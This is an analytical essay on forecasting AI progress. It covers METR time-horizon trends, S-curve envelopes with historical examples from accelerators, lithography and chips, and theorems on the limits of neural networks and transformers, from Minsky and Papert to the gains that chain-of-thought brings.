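The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, released a new model that December. Like Bio Anchors, the model uses effective compute, but it bases its target on METR's time horizon instead of the brain. The forecasters extend the time horizon until it reaches the level they think an "automated coder" would need, meaning an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. They then simulate how compute, human researchers and AI assistance would affect the pace of progress, running the model many times with different inputs. In most of these simulations, better software contributes more than compute to progress towards AGI, so assumptions about methods matter even more than in Bio Anchors.

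The shape of the curve matters a great deal too. The forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to become easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. In the *AI 2027* version, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

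4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

A critic pointed out in 2025 that the starting horizon does not appear in this sum, so an AI that could do only a nanosecond of human work would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could do an hour. The new forecasting model lets users choose an ordinary exponential instead, which moves Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder from about 2029 to 2034.

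The model has no separate term for a new paradigm. The forecasters allow for unknown methods and mistakes by adjusting the results afterwards. Eli Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might have unknown limitations and training data might run short. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the range, giving a 6 percent chance that AGI will still not exist in 2050. These adjustments are honest, but nobody can test them separately from the forecasters' general judgment.

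Kokotajlo also wondered whether to treat new paradigms as "a % chance per year of changing the slope". As an invented example, suppose an AI needs twelve more doublings of its time horizon to reach a target, which would take six years at six months each. If a new method halves the doubling time after two years, the remaining eight doublings take two years instead of four. If such a method has a 15 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance of getting one within the original six years is 62 percent, though one that arrives late saves little time. A fair version would also include the chance of a slowdown and avoid counting progress twice, because the past slope already includes the effect of earlier inventions such as reasoning training.

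Kokotajlo doubts that AI needs a new paradigm before it can automate most AI research. He thinks current systems may have two real limitations: they do not keep learning from experience as people do, and they need far more data. But much larger versions of these systems, trained on a wider range of long tasks, might be able to automate the research without overcoming either limitation. The automated researchers could find the missing methods soon afterwards. On this view, the forecast only assumes that current methods are good enough to help invent their successors, which is a weaker claim than that current methods will take us to AGI.

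## Can a capability trend continue when the method behind it changes?

Like AI forecasters, engineers in other industries have often had to count on improvements that nobody has made yet. Most technologies improve more slowly as they mature, so a trend that lasts for decades has usually relied on several technologies in turn. Some trends have ended because nothing replaced the old technology.

### S-curves and the envelope

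The performance of a single method often follows an S-curve, also called a sigmoid. Progress is slow while people learn to use the method, then fast, then slow again as the method nears its limit. Yearly gains peak at the inflection point, halfway up the curve. If a better method overtakes the old one, the best performance then follows the new method's S-curve. The envelope curve tracks the best performance at each date across all methods, and it can keep rising even though each method's own curve flattens.

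Here is an invented example. Let each method's performance in year t be

performance = K / (1 + e^(−(t − m)))

where K is the method's ceiling and m is the year in which it gets halfway there. Method A has a ceiling of 10 and gets halfway in year 5. Method B has a ceiling of 100 and gets halfway in year 10, and method C has a ceiling of 1,000 and gets halfway in year 15.

| Year | A | B | C | Best available |
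|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| 7.5 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 50 |
| 12.5 | 10 | 92 | 76 | 92 |
| 15 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 993 |

Between years 5 and 15, the best result grows tenfold every five years, although unevenly within each period. In year 7.5, a careful engineer could correctly show that A would never get past 10, and B would still look slightly worse than A. Yet someone who extended the trend would have made the better forecast, and would have kept doing so until year 15. Extending the trend to year 20 gives 5,000, but nobody in this example has invented a fourth method, so the record stays just under 1,000.

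The slope of an envelope reflects how often people found successor methods in the past and how much better those methods were. It cannot show whether another exists. Deep learning is like one of the columns for A, B and C if it is a fixed technique, and like the last column if it is a changing family of methods.

### Trends that outlived their methods

Particle accelerators are the classic case of a trend that continued as the method changed. In the 1950s the physicist M. Stanley Livingston plotted the highest beam energy against the year. Energy had grown roughly tenfold every six or seven years since about 1930, although each type of machine had levelled off. A cyclotron, for example, drives particles around in circles with a voltage that reverses at a fixed rhythm. As the particles approach the speed of light, they become harder to accelerate and fall out of step with the voltage. In 1937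 Hans Bethe and Morris Rose calculated that this would limit cyclotrons to energies not far above those already reached. Their argument was sound for a machine with a fixed rhythm, but in the mid-1940s Vladimir Veksler and Edwin McMillan independently worked out how to vary the rhythm as the particles sped up, and the new machines soon reached energies more than ten times higher.

Later points on the Livingston plot depend on a conversion. Colliders collide two beams head-on, and physicists plot the energy that a single beam would need to produce the same effect by hitting a stationary target. At CERN's first proton collider, which opened in 1971, two beams of 31 GeV (billion electronvolts) were equivalent to one beam of about 2,000 GeV. Effective compute similarly expresses a new method as a larger amount of the old one.

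Optical lithography, the process that prints circuits on chips with light, is a case in which experts kept calculating limits that did not hold. Rebecca Henderson studied it in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1995). The smallest feature a machine can print is about

k · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the rest of the process. With values typical of around 1980 (k = 0.8, λ = 436 nanometres, NA = 0.3), the answer is about 1,200 nanometres. The industry expected electron beams or X-rays to take over near such limits. Henderson found that the forecasters had treated as fixed several things that later improved, including the lenses and chipmakers' ability to work with smaller margins. Much later machines, with k near 0.3, a wavelength of 193 nanometres and water between the lens and the chip, printed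 features of about 43 nanometres. The formula was right all along, but every number in it had changed.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), Clayton Christensen studied disk drive manufacturers who believed that ferrite heads, which read and wrote data, were nearing their limit. Some switched early to thin-film heads but gained no strategic advantage. Others kept working on ferrite and achieved far more with it than their competitors had thought possible. Christensen concluded that a forecast may cause the slowdown it predicts, because a company that expects a technology to reach its limit stops investing in it. Similarly, if AI laboratories move their researchers from pretraining to reinforcement learning, pretraining may appear to reach a ceiling partly because fewer people are working on it.

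### Trends that stopped

The jet airliners of 1958 flew about three times as fast as the propeller airliners of the mid-1930s. At that rate, airliners would have reached about 2,700 km/h by 1980, but they still cruise at around 900. A faster successor, Concorde, flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than slower jets, and its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land.

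The overall airspeed record has a similar history. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) describes three or four generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits and the next replaced it. The last generation, ramjets, reached about 3,500 km/h. Alexander says nobody then had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

Growth in processor clock rates slowed abruptly in the mid-2000s. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 25 MHz in 1989 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, doubling about every two years. At that pace they would have passed 3,000 GHz in 2024, but the fastest ran at about 6 GHz. A chip's power consumption is roughly proportional to V²·f, where V is the voltage and f the clock rate. For decades, smaller transistors let engineers lower V and so raise f without overheating the chip. By the mid-2000s they could no longer lower V by much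 because the transistors leaked too much current, so they put more processors on each chip instead. The GPUs that train neural networks are an extreme example of this approach. The total number of calculations per second kept growing, even though a forecast that extended the earlier trend in clock rates would have been badly wrong.

The trends that continued differ from those that stopped in two ways. First, in accelerators, lithography and disk drives, the obstacle came from a particular design, such as an accelerator voltage that alternated at a fixed frequency, and engineers could change the design. Airliner speeds and chip clock speeds met obstacles common to every design, because every airliner has to push through the air and every silicon chip produces more heat when it runs faster. Second, physicists and chipmakers wanted more of the quantity being tracked and found the money for it,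 while most air passengers preferred cheaper tickets to shorter flights. Accelerators eventually lost this funding advantage, and progress fell behind Livingston's trend as the machines became very expensive. The US Congress cancelled the largest one, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993.

These differences are easier to see in hindsight. In the 1960s, airlines took options on dozens of Concordes, so demand for faster air travel looked strong. AI companies have buyers for more capable systems today, but it is much less clear whether the next obstacle will affect one design or all neural networks.

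### How much did progress speed up in 2024?

The release of reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, is a test of what happens to the AI trend when developers add a new method. The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, began to grow faster around then. METR (2026) published doubling times for its original set of 170 tasks and for a revised set of 228.

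| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the latest acceleration comes from METR's change of tasks. The new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

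We can check the rates against one pair of models. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later, so a doubling time of T days predicts a horizon of

60 × 2^(273/T) minutes

| Doubling time | Prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 158 minutes |
| 131 days | 254 minutes |
| 89 days | 503 minutes |
| METR's measurement | 320 minutes (95% interval 170 to 729) |

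The slow rate's prediction falls just below the interval and the fast rate's lies well inside it, but this is weaker evidence for the fast rate than it seems. METR fitted the fast rate, a doubling every 89 days, to data that include both models, so the comparison favours it. The measured growth is slower, doubling every 113 days. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 minutes, even the slow rate gives about 280 minutes. METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, which could reduce the 320 minutes to as little as 256.

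A fairer test uses a model that METR measured after fitting these rates. According to Globaia, a website that tracks such trends, METR's chart had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes gives about 9 hours for mid-April at the slow rate, 11 at the 131-day rate and 16 at the fast rate. The 17-hour figure favours the fast rate, though METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The writer Dror Poleg reports that METR's later fit for 26 models gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, almost the same as before. One of the people behind the measurements complained in a January post for METR (2026) that many readers overstate their precision. A forecaster can be fairly confident that the horizon has doubled faster than every 196 days since 2024, but should not rely on the 89-day rate.

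Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows a similar change. Epoch fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, an increase that Epoch rounds to 90 percent. The later slope could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. Epoch compared this fit only with a single straight line, not with a curve that steepens gradually. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian model, which may change these slopes.

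### Was reasoning the cause?

Epoch's 90 percent interval for the turning point runs from March 2023 to August 2024. All of it comes before o1-preview, so it is harder to credit reasoning models with the change. Some of the improvement did come earlier. The record had risen by only 1.5 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and an updated GPT-4 Turbo, and then in May 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, raised it by about 4 points.

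But Epoch's method may also place the turning point too early, because it requires the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a faster rate, the fitted line has to steepen before the jump. In its later study of four measures of capability, Epoch AI dropped this requirement and fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The separate lines predicted new results best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

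*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning (their "chain of thought", or CoT). GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, and frontier models' horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the lengths of the horizons aren't directly comparable. But the horizon without written reasoning has grown much more slowly than METR's, which suggests that written reasoning accounts for a good part of the recent growth in METR's horizons.

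More computing power is another possible cause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) proposes a model in which the horizon depends on training compute and better methods. Researchers find those methods by running experiments, which also take compute. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. New methods would then be partly a result of more compute, and the envelope would last only as long as spending on compute kept growing. The model explains the long steady trend well, but it can explain a speed-up in 2024 only if compute also began growing faster. It also deliberately excludes the possibility that AI systems will do the research themselves. That exclusion may matter later. Globaia reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, though METR said the public has to rely on its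 judgment more than would be ideal.

The way METR measures time horizons could also have produced the speed-up. Its formula assumes that every doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models made most of the easier move between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024, close to the time of the speed-up.

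Another result from Nguyen and Fithian makes this explanation less likely. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's line therefore seems to have tracked ability fairly evenly, even where its labels in minutes were misleading, and the speed-up appears in ability as well.

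The speed-up may not extend to all kinds of tasks. The three measures on which Epoch found it concentrate on programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without tools. Developers may not have trained models for such conditions, but WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in the trend. Developers also began using much more test-time compute at about the same time as they adopted the new training, and Epoch does not claim to separate the two effects.

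Given these results, reasoning is the most likely main cause of the speed-up in programming and mathematics. Better pretrained models also helped, starting some months earlier.

### Amodei's account

In January 2025, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies drive AI progress by spending more on a fixed method and by finding ways to make it more efficient. He said these efficiency gains are often about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and very occasionally 10 times, and that companies spend the savings on better models.

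Developers occasionally change what they scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining on internet text, and in 2024 they began to scale reinforcement learning on written reasoning. Amodei argued that the field had reached a "crossover point" because companies were still spending so little on the new stage that raising the amount from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. He thought this also explained how DeepSeek had caught up with o1 so quickly. He expected several companies to be able to build good reasoning models until spending on the new stage had grown.

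Amodei is describing an envelope made of S-curves, and his company was making progress on the newest one. He was also arguing for controls on chip exports, which matter more if large amounts of compute remain decisive. But his account also implies that the extra speed from a new stage should fade unless researchers find something else to scale. A company can increase its spending on a new stage from $1 million to $1 billion very quickly, because the early steps are small compared with its whole budget. After that, spending on the stage can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. If progress stayed fast long after reinforcement learning had become a large part of training costs, either Amodei's explanation was incomplete or researchers had found another source of progress.

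### The dispute over the S-curve

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania claimed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the slowdown might already have begun. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. They presented the S-curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and accepted that growth might well continue.

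An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, the best models of that time had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the fitted curve would level off at around three and a half hours. METR published its estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 eleven days before the date on the preprint. By April 2026 the chart had reached roughly 17 hours. Alexander ranks the paper first in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame", ahead of official forecasts that repeatedly showed the growth of solar power levelling off and birth rates no longer falling.

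The curve went wrong partly because of how Ge and colleagues fitted it. They minimised the squared error in minutes, so the newest models dominated the result. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, and missing it by a factor of ten adds only about 0.1 to the total error, while missing a three-hour horizon by 10 percent adds more than 300. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the same percentage error the same weight for every model. By Ge and colleagues' own measure, their curve was far more accurate than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. They concede that this comparison is unfair because the two fits minimised different errors.

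They also proposed a second model, which Alexander's criticism does not address. It treats a system's horizon as the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The model puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026. If we extend that exponential from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 196 days, it predicts a horizon of five to six hours for July. The chart already showed 17 hours in April, about three times as long, which counts against both the second model and METR's original exponential.

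Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about technologies that multiply each other's effects. If k S-curves have evenly spaced inflection points, their product grows roughly as e^(kx) at first, where x is time. Each time a curve passes its inflection point, k effectively falls by one, so with three technologies the growth rate would fall from 3 to 2 to 1 and then to zero. The theorem assumes that every technology is present and improving from the start. Real inventions arrive at different times, and a new one can speed up growth, as reasoning seems to have done. Ge and colleagues' fitted model allows for this by applying the reasoning boost only to reasoning models. They agree that their forecast depends on whether another breakthrough of similar size will come, and say they cannot tell from the data whether one will.

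Alexander's answer is that the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts a plateau. Such a person should either model the causes of progress in detail or use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for processes that nobody understands. If all we know is that a trend has lasted T years, the rule gives the chance that it will change within the next t years as

t / (T + t)

Alexander counts from 2019, so T is about seven. The chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent, and the median wait is another seven years.

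The result depends on the starting date. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* places around 2024. That makes T about two years, so the chance of another change within two years is 50 percent. Counting from the earlier date gives the age of the whole line of scaled-up language models, while counting from 2024 gives the age of its newest method. Neither count predicts the direction of the next change, and the 2024 change was upward.

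## What do proofs about the limits of neural networks rule out?

A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a method has a limit, which a trend line cannot do. Since the 1960s, researchers have proved that various kinds of neural network cannot do certain tasks. Most of these proofs are correct, but people have often applied them to systems they do not cover.

### The parts of a limit proof

A limit proof shows that no system in a given class can do a given task to a given standard. Bethe and Rose's calculation about cyclotrons had this form and applied only to machines that ran at a fixed frequency.

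What a proof rules out depends on its measure of success as much as on the class of networks it covers. Many theorems about neural networks concern perfect answers to questions of any length. They don't rule out a program that is right 99.9 percent of the time on questions of ordinary length, which may be all its users need.

A forecaster can test a proof about the limits of neural networks by asking what change would take a system outside the class the proof covers, and whether developers already make that change. If they do, the proof does not apply to those systems. If they know what to change but cannot make it work, the limit may hold for years, as it did for the first neural networks.

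### Minsky and Papert

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about the networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced about a decade earlier. In the simplest perceptron, a single unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.

Such a unit cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To get all four cases right, the weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet four conditions:

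| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least zero, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t. The last row requires the opposite, so no weights satisfy every row, and more data or longer training cannot help.

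Two hidden units, placed between the inputs and the output, are enough to solve the problem:

a = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, otherwise 0

b = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, otherwise 0

output = 1 if a − b > 0.5, otherwise 0

Unit a is on when at least one input is on, and unit b is on only when both are. The output is therefore on when exactly one input is.

Minsky and Papert knew this. Their deeper theorems concern perceptrons with many fixed detectors, each receiving input from part of an image, and one trained unit that weighs the detectors' outputs. One such theorem is about parity, the task of telling whether the number of black pixels is odd. (Exclusive-or is parity for two pixels.) They proved that a perceptron can do this only if at least one detector receives input from every pixel in the image.

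To see why, suppose that each detector takes input from at most r of the n pixels. Parity does not depend on where the black pixels are, so we can average the weights over all rearrangements of the image and still have a perceptron that works. The total vote is then a polynomial of degree at most r in k, the number of black pixels. The right answer flips each time k rises by one, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times between k = 0 and k = n. A polynomial of degree at most r can cross a given level at most r times, so r must be at least n.

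Adding layers takes a network out of this class. A deeper network can apply exclusive-or to pairs of pixels, then to pairs of the results, and so on. For a 16-by-16-pixel image, it needs 255 small exclusive-or circuits in eight rounds, and no unit has more than two inputs.

In 1969, however, nobody had a practical way to train the hidden units. Rosenblatt's rule could correct the last unit when the answer was wrong, but it provided no way to tell which hidden unit had caused the error. Gradient descent could not help either, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgment was that the extension to many layers was "sterile", and they called testing that judgment an important research problem. In a 1971 report to their funders, they said they believed networks with hidden layers could do little more than simple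 perceptrons, though they admitted that virtually nothing was known about such networks.

Backpropagation proved the conjecture wrong, though the theorems still hold. Replacing hard thresholds with smooth units makes the error change smoothly with each weight, so a backward pass through the network can calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. In 1986 David Rumelhart and his colleagues used backpropagation to train networks with hidden units on exclusive-or and small parity problems. Historians still disagree about how far the book caused the decline of neural-network research in the 1970s. Minsky and Papert blamed the lack of a better learning rule, which is plausible because knowing that hidden layers would help was of little use until someone could train them.

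### The argument from systematic thought

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a broader argument against neural networks as models of the mind. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. A system that builds sentences from symbols by general rules has this property because the same words and the same rule produce both sentences. A neural network need not have it, since someone could train one to handle the first sentence and not the second. Engineers might build a network that follows such rules, but Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the rules would then explain its behaviour and the network would be only the hardware that runs them.

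This is a philosophical argument, not a theorem, and it does not specify a test that a network could pass or fail. Many researchers tried to answer it with experiments. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes three decades of results as inconclusive, with some networks generalising to new combinations and others not.

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built a task called SCAN to test the argument. A network reads a command such as "jump around right" and has to write out the matching actions, in this case a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. The grammar produces 20,910 commands from 13 words, and the answers use six actions. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, some with attention, and tested them on commands they had not seen.

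| Test | What the network saw in training | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 80 percent of all commands | 99.8% |
| Longer answers | every command that takes up to 22 actions | 20.8% on commands that take 24 to 48 |
| New verb | "jump" only by itself, other verbs in every combination | about 1% |

The networks needed few examples when the test resembled the training. A network trained on just 4 percent of the commands got about 93 percent of the others right. The networks mostly failed when the answers were longer than those in training, and not just because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni gave the best network the correct length of each answer, its score rose only to 60.2 percent. The test with a new verb was the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. A person who knows "walk twice" and has just learned "jump" can follow "jump twice" at once, but the networks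 almost never could.

Critics questioned what the new-verb test measured. In the training data, "jump" never appears next to another word, so a network that learns this has learned something true about its data. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to this, and reports that an architecture that handles word order separately from word meaning did substantially better. *Jump to better conclusions* also argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. But the problem extended beyond one test and one architecture. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), later studies that rearranged familiar words found more signs of systematic behaviour but still concluded that recurrent networks do not learn the rules. Convolutional networks did better on SCAN, but their mistakes followed no pattern,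 which suggests that they had not fully mastered any rule.

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023) said they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, they kept a standard transformer and changed its training. They gave it a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented language. In one puzzle, "dax" might mean a red circle and "lug fep" three blue ones, so "dax fep" should produce three red circles. The words mean something else in the next puzzle, so memorising their meanings doesn't help. The network can reduce its error only by getting better at working out rules from a few examples and combining them. On similar puzzles, 25 people answered about 81 percent of the questions correctly, and the network about 82 percent. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people.

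*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar result. After training on many related tasks, a network correctly handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from the examples it received.

These experiments refute the claim that neural networks cannot behave systematically, but they do not settle why people do. A follower of Fodor could point out that the network became systematic because Lake and Baroni chose training tasks that rewarded it, whereas a symbol system could hardly avoid being systematic. The network still failed on SCAN's longer answers. The refutation matters more than the question about people for forecasting what AI will be able to do, because developers can choose the training tasks.

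### A transformer that answers at once

Transformers have a limit of their own because they do most of their work in parallel. Computer scientists describe it with circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. TC0 is the class of tasks that circuits of threshold gates can do when the depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers, as well as parity.

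Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers in a single pass can only solve problems in TC0, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. Such a circuit can do the multiplication and addition that attention requires at one position. The transformer processes all positions at the same time, so each layer adds a fixed amount of depth. The number of layers does not change with the length of the text, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

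The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, which may grow slowly with the length of the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision far beyond anything practical, so using more precise numbers doesn't avoid the limit. Making the layers bigger doesn't avoid it either, as long as the number of layers is fixed.

The tasks outside TC0 include many that seem to need a long sequence of steps. One example is tracking where each of five numbered cups ends up after a shuffle. If TC0 is smaller than the class NC1, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, then no transformer can do this perfectly in one pass for shuffles of every length. On similar assumptions, a transformer cannot use one pass to solve every planning problem or to always decide whether a set of if-then rules is consistent.

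Merrill and Sabharwal point out that these results apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and the theorem does not specify the length required. For the cups, that length could be very large. A network can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, which halves the list in each round. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. Large models have dozens of layers, so with suitable weights they could in principle handle shuffles much longer than any person would attempt. No comparable shortcut is known for the harder planning and logic problems.

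They also suggest, more speculatively, that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, because the parallel processing that makes transformers quick to train also keeps their computation shallow. If they are right, replacing attention with an equally parallel mechanism would not remove these limits.

### What written steps add

LLMs can answer over many passes, writing one token at a time and reading back what they have written. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that their theorem does not cover models that do this. Before the proof appeared, other researchers had already shown that language models reason better when they use this process to write out a chain of thought.

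Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the written steps add. With the cups, the model can write down the arrangement after each swap, so each step only has to apply one swap to the latest arrangement, which is easy in one pass. The general proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the model writes one token recording what changed on the tape. To find the current symbol at any place on the tape, it uses attention to look back for the most recent change there.

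| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | only tasks in TC0 | tracking the cups through shuffles of every length |
| About log n | perhaps slightly more | telling whether a route exists through a map of one-way streets |
| About n | track the cups, or follow any other machine with a fixed number of states | tasks that need much more than n² time, or more memory than about n |
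| About n² | find the route through the one-way streets | tasks that need much more than n⁴ time |
| Any fixed power of n | exactly the tasks that an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time | everything harder |

The first two entries in the last column depend on unproved but standard conjectures. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that a transformer with no limit on its written steps can imitate any Turing machine. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need more layers as they grew.

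The proofs use an idealised form of attention and a slight change to normalisation, so they do not describe any commercial model exactly. The number of steps can also be impractically large, since n² is 100 million for an input of 10,000 tokens. Researchers have therefore begun to calculate the fewest written steps that various tasks require. Developers can use these results to estimate how much computation a correct answer will take, whereas the 2022 theorem showed only that one pass is not enough.

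This fits the finding that language models' time horizons have grown much more slowly when the models are not allowed to write out their reasoning. But that finding is not a test of the theorem, because the tasks in the study were finite and developers now train their models to rely on doing so.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Most of the theorems so far have concerned whether suitable weights exist, but training also has to find them. Training must fail if no suitable weights exist, and it may fail even if they do. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore warn that their positive results do not show that a transformer can learn to use its written steps well.

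Optimists about neural networks sometimes overlook what a proof leaves open, too. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can match any continuous function over a limited range as closely as we like, if it has enough units. The theorem does not establish how many units or examples that takes, or whether gradient descent will find the weights.

Parity, or whether the number of black pixels in an image is odd or even, illustrates the gap between what a network can compute and what training finds. For 256 pixels, a network needs only one hidden layer of 256 units. The first unit is on if at least one pixel is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output alternately adds and subtracts these units, giving 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one. But gradient descent rarely finds this solution from random images. A network that uses all but one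 of the pixels still does no better than guessing, so the gradient gives almost no information about how to improve. The task becomes easy if the training examples include a running answer after each pixel, because each step is then a single exclusive-or. Written steps can therefore help training find a solution, as well as increase what a network can express.

The SCAN failures were failures of training in this sense. Networks trained on a random 80 percent of the commands got almost all the others right, so weights that handle nearly the whole language existed. Training on data in which "jump" always stood alone led to different weights. Lake and Baroni later changed which weights training found, without needing a new architecture.

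### A proof about every possible learner

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They accept that human thought is a kind of computation, so a suitable program exists. But they argue that finding it is intractable, meaning the time required grows explosively as the situations become more complex. They intend the result to cover every method of machine learning, including those not yet invented.

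They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She has to find a program, no larger than her computer's memory allows, that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If people would do either of two things out of ten possible ones, chance is 20 percent. For situations described by 100 binary digits, a score of 20.01 percent could be enough. She doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries.

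The proof connects her task to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. In Hirahara's problem, we are given examples from an unknown source and promised that either a small, efficient program predicts the source perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. We have to determine which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could run it on examples from the source and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it did better than chance, the source would be predictable, and if it repeatedly failed, the source would not be. The learning method would then solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible on standard assumptions, so no such method can exist.

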